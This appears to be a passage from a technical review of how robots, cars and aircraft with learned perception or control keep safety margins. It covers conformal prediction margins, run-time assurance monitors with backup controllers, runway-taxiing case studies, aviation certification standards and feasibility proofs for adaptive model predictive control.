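| Adjusted λ, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Adjusted λ, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | 1.12–1.27 m | 3.6–4.0 m | No |

With a large enough step size, the adjusted planner was faster than the one with ACI margins and had no collisions. But the theorem limits only the average loss, which here means keeping an average distance of at least 2 m. Every planner in the table kept that average, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, so the guarantee can't explain why some runs were safe. All the results come from a single scene with the same start and goal.

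### Worst-case predictions after an alarm

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes a planner that switches between two ways of predicting where a pedestrian will go. In normal operation, it uses the average prediction of ten small networks, with no error margin. The uncertainty signal is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of the networks' predictions, which is the variance in the direction where they disagree most. When this variance exceeds a calibrated threshold, the planner instead avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. At 3 m/s, this is a circle 12 m across after two seconds.

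In the hardest test, called "insurance fraud," the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car. In 20 simulations per method, the adaptive planner had no collisions. The planner that always trusted the networks had collisions, as did the conformal method of Lindemann and colleagues, whose calibration data included no one who ran at cars. A planner that always assumed the worst also avoided collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

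With ordinary pedestrians, the adaptive planner got past the crossing in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the planner that always relied on the networks. In the other runs, the car avoided a collision but did not get past. With so few simulations, the difference between the planners could easily be due to chance.

The detector raised false alarms on 4.4% of normal behaviour, close to the 4% target, and caught 91.3% of abnormal behaviour. Contreras and colleagues also applied it to Trajectron++, a large prediction network, and counted a whole trajectory as abnormal if any step raised the alarm. By this rule, the detector caught 91.7% of abnormal trajectories but also flagged 13.9% of normal ones.

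This design is weakest when it switches to the worst-case planner. Before the alarm sounds, no constraint requires the car to keep enough room for that planner to find a path later. A late alarm could therefore leave the car with no safe plan, even if the worst-case prediction is correct.

### Errors in the robot's own motion

The planners above assume that the robot will move as its model predicts. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) presents a method that drops this assumption and works with any planner. For each of 100 calibration problems, the method makes ten plans, carries them out on the real system, and records the largest gap between a planned path and the actual one. The conformal rule turns the 100 gaps into a single radius *q*. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the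 goal region by *q*.

They tested this in simulation on a six-variable quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances. As the target probability rose from 30% to 90%, the share of plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% to 100%. Without tightening, the share was about 55% on the same problems. These figures exclude problems for which the planner found no plan, which became more common as *q* grew. The share was far above the 30% target probably because *q* covers the worst of ten plans, while the robot carries out only one.

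The radius doesn't change during operation, so the envelope is not adaptive. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) lets the margin depend on the state and the action. One network predicts the robot's next state, and another predicts the size and direction of the first network's error. Weighted conformal prediction scales the predicted error, giving more weight to calibration points near the planned state. A point at distance *D* has weight ρ^D, where ρ is at most 1.

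The planner chooses a path together with a feedback controller, and calculates how far the errors could push the robot from the path despite the controller's corrections. These possible deviations form a tube around the path, and the whole tube has to avoid the obstacles. The cost function also favours paths close to the calibration data.

If a 15-step plan is allowed a 10% chance of failure, each step is allowed a 1 in 150 chance. The margin is then finite only if the weights of the calibration points add up to at least 149. When ρ is small, the weights fall short of this for a robot far from its calibration data, so the margin is infinite and the robot has no plan. Raising ρ close to 1 keeps the margin finite, but the margin then depends mostly on errors from places unlike the current one.

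The system adds new measurements to its calibration set during operation. In a test where a simulated car left its training region, the errors exceeded the margin at first, when the margin mattered most, and gradually came back within it as the car collected data. This took longer with a larger original calibration set, because each new measurement had less influence.

In another test, a car had to cross an unfamiliar region to reach its goal. It succeeded in all ten runs with the adaptive method and in eight with ordinary MPC. A simulated 12-variable quadcopter succeeded in eight of ten runs with the adaptive method and in four with ordinary MPC, though that difference could be due to chance. Each planning step for the quadcopter took 222 ms with the adaptive method and 63 ms with ordinary MPC. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the tube may need to widen faster. Their guarantee also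 weakens with every replanning step. If the allowed failure probability is 1 in 150 per step, the guarantee provides no assurance after 150 steps, even if conditions never change.

### Frozen robots and people who react

Suppose a robot has to pass between two people standing 6 m apart, with r = 0.5 m and a margin that grows by 0.5 m for each second of prediction. The permitted gap is 4 m wide if the robot would reach them in one second, but closed if it would take five. Lindemann and colleagues, citing Trautman and Krause (2010), call this the robot freezing problem, in which the predicted uncertainty becomes so large that the robot deadlocks.

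Replanning helps if the robot can move closer in the meantime, because the gap opens as the prediction covers less time. A shorter planning horizon also helps, but the planner may then detect a danger too late. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, so a planner that looks only two seconds ahead can choose a speed from which the car can't stop in time.

Freezing is not always safe either. In the busy square, the ACI margins sometimes grew so large that the robot had no path and stood still, and pedestrians then walked into it. These pedestrians came from video recorded without the robot, and people who could see it would usually have walked around it. This result is therefore too pessimistic, but it also points to a gap in the theory.

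Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change how other people move, which they argue is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians. But caution can also change people's behaviour. If the car in the earlier example increases its gap from 12.5 to 35.9 m, another driver may move into it. A 4.5 m car that merges into the middle leaves about 16 m in front of the first car, which has to slow down again. Pedestrians who learn that a car always stops for them may step out more often. Calibration data collected with narrower margins would contain few of these events, so the prediction errors could grow and widen the margins further.

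The pedestrian tests by Fisac et al., Lindemann et al. and Lekeufack et al. could not show this effect because the people followed prerecorded paths. Dixit et al.'s theory allows for it, but ACI reacts only after a miss. Lindemann et al. suggest robust conformal prediction, which requires deciding in advance how far people's behaviour might shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines such robust margins with repeated updates to the robot's policy.

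## Switching to a backup controller in aircraft

Run-time assurance can take control away from the learned component, which tighter constraints, smaller safe sets and wider planning margins do not do. A trusted monitor checks an untrusted function, and a switch hands control to a backup when the monitor detects danger. The design comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller may perform better than a simple one, but engineers can often verify only the simple one, so they let the complex one fly the aircraft only while the simple one could still recover it. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer to enforce safety in vehicles that use large pretrained AI models.

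*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why run-time assurance appeals to aircraft makers. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They do this partly by tracing the code to the requirements, but nothing in a neural network's code traces to a designer's intention. Run-time assurance allows the network to have unintended behavior, as long as the monitor and the backup keep that behavior from endangering the aircraft.

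### Leaving time for the backup

A backup that takes over at the edge of the runway is too late. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at speed *v*, with its nose pointing an angle θ away from the runway direction. The monitor and the switch together take *t* seconds to react, and the backup then brakes at *a* without steering. Before it stops, the aircraft drifts sideways by

(vt + v²/(2a)) sin θ.

At 5 m/s, with θ = 10°, t = 1.5 s and a = 1 m/s², the drift is 3.5 m. If the pavement ends 10 m from the centreline, the monitor must trigger by the time the aircraft is 6.5 m from the centreline. At 10 m/s the drift is 11.3 m, so this backup can't keep the aircraft on the pavement even if the trouble starts on the centreline.

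A popular rule is to simulate the next few seconds under the untrusted controller and switch to the backup only if the simulation ends in failure. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with a three-state example that this rule can be unsafe. From the starting state, the untrusted controller leads to a state that is not itself a failure, but from which both controllers lead to failure. A one-step simulation ends before the failure, so the rule allows the move. A longer simulation doesn't solve the problem, because for any simulation length, one can construct a system in which the unavoidable failure occurs after the simulation ends.

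The remedy is to switch to the backup at the edge of the recoverable set, a set of safe states that the system will not leave once the backup takes over. This set can be smaller than the safe set because it depends on what this particular backup would do rather than on the best possible control. Switching there is safe but sometimes earlier than necessary, since the untrusted controller might have turned back by itself.

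Miller and colleagues therefore train the switch with reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for every step in which the untrusted controller flies, and a failure costs

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step, γ the discount factor and *n* the number of steps. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.995 and n = 400, the penalty is about 1,500, more than any later or earlier rewards could make up for. They prove that the best policy under these rewards is safe, provided a safe policy exists. Training finds only an approximation to the best policy, however, so the evidence for the trained switch comes from tests. In simulations that included an aircraft following a leader among buildings, the simulate-ahead rules violated safety in some scenarios and the trained switch in none. It also let the untrusted controller fly more of the time in most scenarios.

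The recoverable set is often hard to compute, and the backup may be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verification before the flight with checks during it. Miller and colleagues describe the method as relying on a sequence of safe moves that the software computes in advance for the backup. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

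Some backups cannot be undone once triggered. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, study a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute. In training, the penalty is 1 for leaving the permitted flight area and α for opening the parachute. If one ignores discounting and assumes that the parachute keeps the drone inside the area, the best policy is to open it when the chance of leaving exceeds α. With α = 0.1, it should open at a 10% risk, so up to nine in ten deployments at that threshold would be unnecessary. That rate might be acceptable over a crowd but wasteful over a field.

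### Monitoring the aircraft or the network

The parachute monitor uses the drone's velocity, the wind, and the direction and distance to the edge of the flight area. It needs no uncertainty signal because it works the same way whatever is causing the drone to head for the edge. A monitor of the aircraft's state can therefore respond to errors that no uncertainty signal would reveal, such as those of a network that is consistently wrong on familiar images. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation compelling. They cite Auto GCAS, which steers a fighter jet away from the ground if a crash is imminent and in which the untrusted function is usually a human pilot.

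But a state monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of the state, and the danger has to show up in that measurement early enough for the backup controller to act. A monitor of the learned component may give an earlier warning by checking whether the input is unfamiliar, the network's internal activity is unusual, or the output is implausible. However, it can reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones, as the tests on runway images in fog and noise showed.

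The landing system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* checks its network's output with a test that is not learned. The network estimates where the four corners of the runway lie in the image, which gives eight numbers. The aircraft's position and orientation account for six of them, leaving two to test whether the corners are consistent with each other. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the estimated corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by the variance the network predicted for it.

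If the predicted variances are right, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 in only 1% of cases. If every standard deviation is half what it should be, the false-alarm rate rises to 32%. If every one is double what it should be, an error must be twice as large to set off the alarm. The check clearly separated altered cases from normal ones in a test that moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in every image, but this test covered only one kind of error, and a very large one. The check cannot detect an error that shifts all four corners together to match another possible position of the aircraft, because the mismatches stay near zero.

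### Who checks the monitor

Civil aviation assigns each function a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Fenn and colleagues explain that run-time assurance normally lets engineers apply level A where it is easiest, to the monitor, the switch and the backup, and develop the complex function only to level C. This works if the monitor is much simpler than the function it monitors.

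Many monitors that detect out-of-distribution inputs to a neural network are neural networks too, so engineers would have to assure the monitor to a higher level than anyone knows how to reach for the network it monitors. Cofer lists the same potential problem, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

Fenn and colleagues name three conditions for a level A monitor around a level C network. The network must meet level C, the monitor must detect every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail. They think isolation could meet the third condition, but find it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two.

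Simpler monitors have their own difficulties. Software that checks whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain needs a complete definition of that domain, but a camera can encounter conditions that nobody thought to list. Inputs that look familiar but make the network fail are even harder to detect, because engineers can't write rules for failures they don't anticipate. If the monitor receives images that the network's software has cropped and normalised, that software must also meet level A.

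Engineers could give the monitor its own sensors, perhaps one that measures visibility. Fenn and colleagues cite an objection from the designers of another architecture, who expect the main system's perception to be better resourced and more capable than the monitor's. A crude independent sensor may misjudge the situation more often, but a monitor that shares the network's camera also shares causes of failure, such as a dirty lens.

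Of the two learned switches described above, Lazarus and colleagues restrict theirs to a weighted sum of a few understandable quantities because they expect a deep network to be too hard to verify. The switch that Miller and colleagues trained for aircraft among buildings is a neural network with 644,611 parameters. It may choose better moments to switch, but under the usual allocation it would need the level A assurance that its designers wanted to avoid providing for the controller. Fenn and colleagues allow that engineers may be able to verify a neural network switch if they can specify its switching logic precisely.

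### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

Taxiing along a runway is the most studied test case. A network such as TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading error and its offset from the centreline, and a simple controller steers using these estimates. Almost all the tests use the X-Plane flight simulator.

The studies define failure differently, so their success rates are not comparable. Boeing required its network to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets the limit at 2 m. Other work counts a failure only when the aircraft leaves the runway, which happens at an offset of 10 m on one runway.

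*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) first maps where such a system fails. A tool called SYSAI runs the simulator, fits a statistical model to the results, and picks the next test that should be most informative, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. This reduces the number of runs needed, which matters because each run down the runway takes about three minutes.

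One network had trained only on images from 9:00 in the morning. It did well until early afternoon, but after 14:00 the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. He and Schumann therefore proposed a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. The rule has the advantage of needing no learned monitor, but it still allows the system to operate for half an hour after performance begins to drop. It also uses the time as a stand-in for the angle of the sun, which at any given hour varies with the season and the airport.

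They list 28 rules, which a separate program checks using signals it reads once a second. The table gives some of the rules.

| Subject | Rule | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's path | Must not be near the right edge and still pointing right for more than 10 seconds | The network's own estimates |
| Network's output | Must not jump around, or stay frozen for long | The network's own estimates |
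| Conditions | Time of day within limits; image not too blurred | Clock and image-checking software |
| Camera | If dirt covers certain parts of the image, switch to the other network | Image-checking software |
| Switching | Must not go back and forth too often | The monitor's own record |

The rule about the aircraft's path takes the state from the network it is supposed to check, even though it looks like a state monitor. If the network reports an offset of zero when the aircraft is 8 m to the right of the centreline, the rule is satisfied. Ten seconds is also long enough for an aircraft at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10° to move 8.7 m sideways, so the rule needs a threshold close to the centreline or help from the separate rule on large heading errors.

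The design has two networks and a conventional backup. One network performs better overall but fails when dirt covers particular parts of the lens. The other is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. If the active network breaks a rule, the monitor tries the other network before switching to the conventional backup. A limit on repeated switching keeps the system from going back and forth between the networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays stable. He and Schumann report how each network performs, but they don't report a test in which the switching itself keeps an aircraft on the runway.

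Cofer's demonstration does include such tests, and its monitors estimate the offset themselves. The preferred method adds up the sideways velocity from GPS, but small errors accumulate, so a velocity error of 0.05 m/s becomes an offset error of 3 m after a minute. Another method finds the painted centreline with conventional edge detection. It can reset the GPS estimate to remove the accumulated error, and it replaces GPS when GPS is missing or has the larger estimated error. If both are unavailable, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. This estimate drifts even faster, since an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces an offset error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

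The system then predicts the aircraft's offset and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates. In the earlier example, cutting the speed from 5 to 2.5 m/s reduces the drift before a stop from 3.5 to 1.2 m. The design also has a learned-component monitor, which checks whether the images resemble the training data. It helps decide when the aircraft may return to normal after slowing or halting. This keeps the less trustworthy signal out of the decision to intervene, but a halt could still end too early if the monitor wrongly classifies images as familiar.

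To provoke failures, Cofer's team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered the aircraft at 4 p.m.; another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and the aircraft stayed safe. Cofer gives no failure rates or counts of unnecessary stops, so the demonstrations show that the parts work together but not how reliably. In a later talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer reports a flight demonstration of run-time assurance around a neural collision-avoidance system.

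### Training a monitor on failures of the whole aircraft

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) uses a learned monitor. As in Lin and colleagues' work, the monitor predicts danger directly, in this case whether the aircraft will run off the runway.

For each of 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, they use reachability analysis to find the positions and headings from which TaxiNet's steering takes the aircraft off the runway within eight seconds. This requires more than a million simulated images per combination. They then train a classifier on 240,000 labelled images to recognise the dangerous ones. In principle, eight seconds is enough for the backup in the earlier example, which needs 6.5 seconds to react and stop from 5 m/s.

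The tests used a new time of day at the three training airports and at two new ones. The classifier recognised between 90.3% of dangerous images at the worst airport and 97.4% at the best. Some of what it learned is sensible, such as treating images from near the runway's edge as dangerous by day but not at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet. But it still misses some dangerous images, and these misses can persist from one image to the next.

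Gupta and colleagues report that their monitor outperformed ensemble uncertainty and detectors based on prediction error. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extend the method to more conditions and use conformal prediction to guarantee that the monitor detects a minimum share of failures. The guarantee covers only failures exchangeable with the calibration data. The researchers also retrain TaxiNet on the failures they find, which can reduce how often the backup controller has to take over.

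### Confidence in the assumptions behind a proof

A monitor that estimates how uncertain the situation is could support finer responses than a halt. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2021) starts from a safety proof that engineers completed before deployment. During operation, the software estimates how likely each of the proof's assumptions is to hold.

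Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle moves as its model predicts and that the obstacle detector's distance error stays within a bound. Not every assumption matters all the time. If the detector reports an obstacle, the software can ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle, but the distance error becomes important. If it reports none, the reverse is true. (Their formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false obstacles, apparently by mistake; their explanation has them the right way round.)

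The estimates are hard to combine because the assumptions may not be independent. Suppose four relevant assumptions hold with probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 90%. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is the product, 83%. But murky water can break several at once, and if the relationship between the assumptions is unknown, the probability could be anywhere from 82% to 90%. This is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption may do no harm. Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without measured results, and they do not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence falls.

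*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the rate of accidents instead. It uses bow-tie diagrams, which link a threat to its possible consequences and show the barriers that might stop it. In the paper's example, the threat is something in a car's path, one barrier is the learned controller, and another is automatic emergency braking. The controller's chance of success depends on an out-of-distribution monitor. Emergency braking's chance of success falls from 83% in little or no rain to 4% in the heaviest rain, and to zero if the radar fails.

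Suppose, using invented rates, that an obstacle appears once a minute and the controller handles 95% of them. If the barriers fail independently, the car would collide about every two hours in dry weather and every 21 minutes in the heaviest rain. If the monitor also lowers the controller's estimated success to 70%, the estimated time between collisions in that rain falls to three and a half minutes. An operator could set a speed limit for each range of risk, or stop the car above a certain level.

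In 600 simulated car drives, Hartsell and colleagues found that estimated risk correlated strongly with collisions. Each estimate added only 0.3 ms to the monitors' computation time. They also tested the method, more briefly, on an underwater vehicle. An aircraft would need its own barriers and probabilities, and the probabilities would be hard to measure because failures are rare.

### When the aircraft's limits change

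Ice or damage can change what an aircraft is able to do, so even a perfect state monitor may be enforcing the wrong limits. The slowest speed at which a wing can carry the aircraft is

v_min = √(2nW/(ρSC)),

where W is the weight, *n* the load factor (1 in level flight), ρ the air density, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient. If ice lowers C by 25%, v_min rises by 15%, from 120 to 139 knots for example. A monitor with a fixed limit of 130 knots would then accept a speed at which the aircraft stalls.

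Software could re-estimate C in flight and adjust the minimum speed limit, but normal flight reveals little about the maximum because the wing reaches it only near the stall. Similarly, driving at a steady speed on a wet road reveals little about how hard the car can brake. The estimate therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as extra drag, and a model of how they relate to lost lift. Until the estimate is good, a cautious system should assume the worst plausible C. If the new limit is above the current speed, the aircraft must speed up, for example by lowering its nose, as well as avoid flying slower.

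### What aviation standards ask for

The standard closest to these designs is ASTM F3269, on run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. According to He and Schumann, the 2017 version treats an AI component's output as unassured even if its inputs are sound, and requires separately certified traditional software to monitor the component continuously and switch to an assured backup if necessary. On that reading, a learned out-of-distribution detector can't serve as the assured monitor, though it could supply an additional signal. Cofer says the practical aim is to let a manufacturer improve the network later without recertifying the whole vehicle, which would be possible if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts the monitors.

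In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a broader approach in its first guidance for machine learning. The objectives that He and Schumann list include a safety assessment of the system, measures of the component's performance and reliability, and "quantifiable generalization guarantees". Applicants must also decide whether gaps in this evidence call for further risk mitigation, which a run-time monitor can provide. An uncertainty score does not count as evidence under any of the listed objectives. The landing-system paper presents its calibrated uncertainties as a step towards meeting EASA's guidance, but says that compliance would require testing both the calibration and the corner check across diverse operating conditions.

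In 2023, the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting AS6983, a process standard for machine learning. Fenn and colleagues (2023) found that its guidance on architecture was largely implicit, and that there was no guidance yet on what evidence would justify confidence in an architecture with learned components.

Fenn and colleagues are also sceptical of adaptive envelopes. They examine a design for road vehicles that accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky, so that the vehicle doesn't always have to assume the worst. This design needs trustworthy uncertainty estimates, but a network can be confidently wrong. It also needs to recognise a low-risk situation, which may depend on the same perception that is in doubt. Their main objection is that FAA and EASA principles for fail-safe design call for margins against "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".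 Reducing a margin because everything looks normal removes protection against those conditions, and many small reductions across an air traffic system can add up. They consider the design unlikely to be acceptable for critical functions in its current form.

The objection is weaker against an envelope that starts from the certified margin and only tightens when uncertainty rises. Such an envelope always keeps the original protection, but it removes the main economic reason to adapt, which is to fly or drive closer to the limit when the signal is good.

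## When invariance and stability survive a changing envelope

A state that was safe under a small error margin may have no permitted action when the margin grows. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle reported 40 m away. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop, so with ε = 0 it is exactly at its speed limit. If ε then jumps to 10 m, only 30 m is guaranteed to be clear.

Most theorems behind safety filters concern a fixed set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there. An adaptive envelope replaces one set with another while the system is moving. Even if both sets are control invariant, meaning that some action always keeps the system inside, a car in the old set may be outside the new one when the switch happens.

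### How fast the margin may grow

With the error margin included, the car's barrier function is

h = d − ε − v²/(2a),

where *a* is the planned deceleration. While the car brakes at *b*, its distance to the obstacle falls at *v* and its speed falls at *b*, so

ḣ = v(b/a − 1) − ε̇.

If the car brakes at the planned *a*, this equals −ε̇, so any growth in the margin at the edge of the envelope, where *h* = 0, makes *h* negative.

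The car can tolerate some growth if it keeps braking in reserve. Suppose the engineers compute the envelope with *a*, but the brakes can deliver a larger a_max. At the edge, *h* then stays nonnegative as long as

ε̇ ≤ v(a_max/a − 1).

With a = 5 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s², the margin may grow at up to 12 m/s when v = 20 m/s and up to 6 m/s when v = 10 m/s.

Any sudden jump, even a small one, breaks this condition. But the reserve can still prevent a collision, because at 8 m/s² the car stops from 20 m/s in 25 m. After the jump to ε = 10 m, it would stop in time if it reacted within a quarter of a second. Keeping this reserve lowers the speed limit in ordinary driving, to 20 m/s at 40 m instead of the 25.3 m/s that the brakes would allow.

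These limits are hard for an uncertainty signal to meet. With a margin of 5 m per unit of score, a limit of 12 m/s on the margin's growth allows the score to rise by 2.4 units per second, or 0.24 units between checks at 10 Hz. An unfamiliar object can enter the camera's view between two frames and raise the score by much more. In the earlier example, the score rose from 2 to 6 and ε from 10 to 30 m. A car that had been travelling at its limit of 17.3 m/s would then have only 10 m of road known to be clear, but would need 18.8 m to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s².

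Smoothing the score limits how fast ε grows, but it doesn't slow the growth of the actual error. If the error jumps to 30 m and the smoothed margin takes two seconds to catch up, the car drives for two seconds with too small a margin. The proof requires a margin that both covers the error and grows slowly, so someone has to argue that the error itself can't grow quickly. That assumption may be reasonable for fog that thickens over a minute, but not for mud that suddenly covers the lens.

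Relaxing the envelope carries a delayed risk. When ε falls, *h* rises, which causes no immediate problem. But the car then speeds up until it is back at the edge of the envelope, with no spare distance if the score rises again.

### Sets that only shrink

Robust adaptive model predictive control avoids the problem by never letting the uncertainty grow. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (Köhler, Kötting and colleagues, 2019) starts with a set Θ₀ that contains the true values of the machine's unknown parameters, such as its mass. After each step, the software discards parameter values that could not have produced the observed motion under any allowed disturbance. Each set Θ(t+1) therefore lies inside Θ(t) and still contains the true values.

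Recursive feasibility follows from this. At each step, the planner has a sequence of actions and a tube, which is a sequence of sets containing every state the system could reach under any remaining parameter values and any allowed disturbance. Every set in the tube satisfies the constraints, and repeating the last action keeps the system in the last set. At the next step, the planner can drop the first action and repeat the last one. This plan is valid because the parameter set has not grown, so the old tube still contains every possible future. The same argument applies at every later step. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves recursive feasibility under the same condition, that each parameter set lies inside the one before.

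In a numerical example with two parameters known to within 1%, Köhler and colleagues found that 40 steps of data shrank the parameter range to 2.5% of its original width and the tube at the end of the plan to less than half its original width. Control performance over the first 50 steps improved by only 3.5%, perhaps because there was little uncertainty to remove.

An OOD alarm breaks the premise because the software may have to restore values it had ruled out. Suppose a car's braking could be anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s². A test stop narrows the range to 4.3 to 4.7 m/s², which raises the speed limit for stopping within 40 m from 15.5 to 18.5 m/s. If the car then reaches a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², new measurements will contradict every value in the narrowed range. The software can restore the original range, but at 18.5 m/s the car now needs 57 m to stop.

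Köhler and colleagues suggest an extension for parameters that change by at most a known amount ω per step. The planner uses a parameter range that grows by ω for each step it looks ahead. They warn that cutting this range off at the original limits complicates the feasibility proof. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) does prove recursive feasibility for a changing system. The proof requires each new prediction of the parameter range at a given future time to lie inside the previous prediction for that time. It also requires the final set of the plan to be invariant for every parameter value in the original range. The current range can therefore grow, but only as far as the planner had already allowed for.

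This generalizes the braking reserve and can be just as restrictive. Suppose road conditions can reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s² per second, down to the original minimum of 3 m/s². Starting from 4.3 m/s² at 18.5 m/s, the car must allow 53 m to stop, nearly as much as if it had never learned that the road was dry. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) similarly notes that its guarantees come from making the controller more conservative.

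Other proofs change the requirement on the end of the plan. *Robust Model Predictive Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (2018) requires a final set that remains control invariant when the disturbance set changes between steps. Conformal margins can grow or shrink as predictions hit or miss, and Cherenson and Panagou assume recursive feasibility, which their conformal method cannot guarantee by itself. They describe it as a property of the controller under the particular sequence of margins, and one might verify it by computing a feasible region for each margin size.

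### A verified backup plan at every step

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter that does not require a new plan to exist at every step. The filter keeps the last good plan in memory. At each step, it searches for an N-step plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and which ends in a known safe set. If it finds none, it plans with a horizon of N − 1, which is possible because the rest of the previous plan still works. After N failures in a row, the system has reached the safe set, and a local controller takes over.

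Model errors make the system drift from the plan, so the filter tightens the constraints more for later steps. At step *i*, it reduces the permitted range by the fraction

sᵢ = s(1 − ρ^(i/2))/(1 − √ρ),

where *s* sets the size of the tightening and ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. Wabersich and Zeilinger used s = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 for a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting the top by more than 5°. By the end of its 20-step plan, the tightening reaches 38%. With these values, a plan of 58 steps would have no permitted range left, so a longer horizon is not always better. The pendulum learned to swing up in eight attempts without breaking its limits, whereas the learning controller broke them without the filter.

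But the old plan still depends on the old error bound. Suppose the car at 20 m/s was planning to brake within the reported 40 m when ε jumped to 10 m. The jump could mean that fog has just arrived, in which case the earlier estimate is still good. The obstacle hasn't moved, so the car can measure its own progress with wheel sensors and stop in time. The jump could also mean that the estimate was wrong all along, in which case the same plan ends in a collision.

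*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* covers the first case. Its planner computes a normal plan and a backup plan at every step, and both must start with the same action. If the alarm goes off after that action, the system has already begun a verified backup plan, which needs only the measurements that are still reliable.

One simulation shows why a system needs a backup plan before the alarm. A drone had to cross a road and could land on either side but not on the road. Constrained to have a backup plan, the drone slowed near the road until it found a plan that could reach the far side, then crossed. A version that looked for a backup only after its vision failed crash-landed in the road.

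The first theorem in the paper guarantees that the system stays within its constraints, provided that perception errors stay within a chosen limit until the alarm. The second allows for missed alarms. From each calibration run with a perception fault, the software takes only the score at the first faulty step. This gives one case per run and avoids the problem of correlated frames. With *n* such cases, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least

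1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − TV.

Here δ is the chosen risk, and TV is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much faults in service differ from faults in calibration. With δ = 4%, n = 99 and TV = 0, the guarantee is 95%. With fewer than 20 recorded faults, the monitor can keep the total risk to 5% only by raising the alarm every time. Faults unlike the recorded ones could make TV so large that nothing is guaranteed.

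The test simulated an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane. Its perception network was trained on clear mornings, but the weather could turn bad partway through a run. The backup was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the monitor stayed within its limit on missed faults over 900 new runs, with almost no false alarms even at a 5% risk. With the risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the backup interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. The others stopped unnecessarily, because a large perception error doesn't always take an aircraft off the runway. The calibration runs came from the same mixture of weather as the tests, so the results don't cover unanticipated weather.

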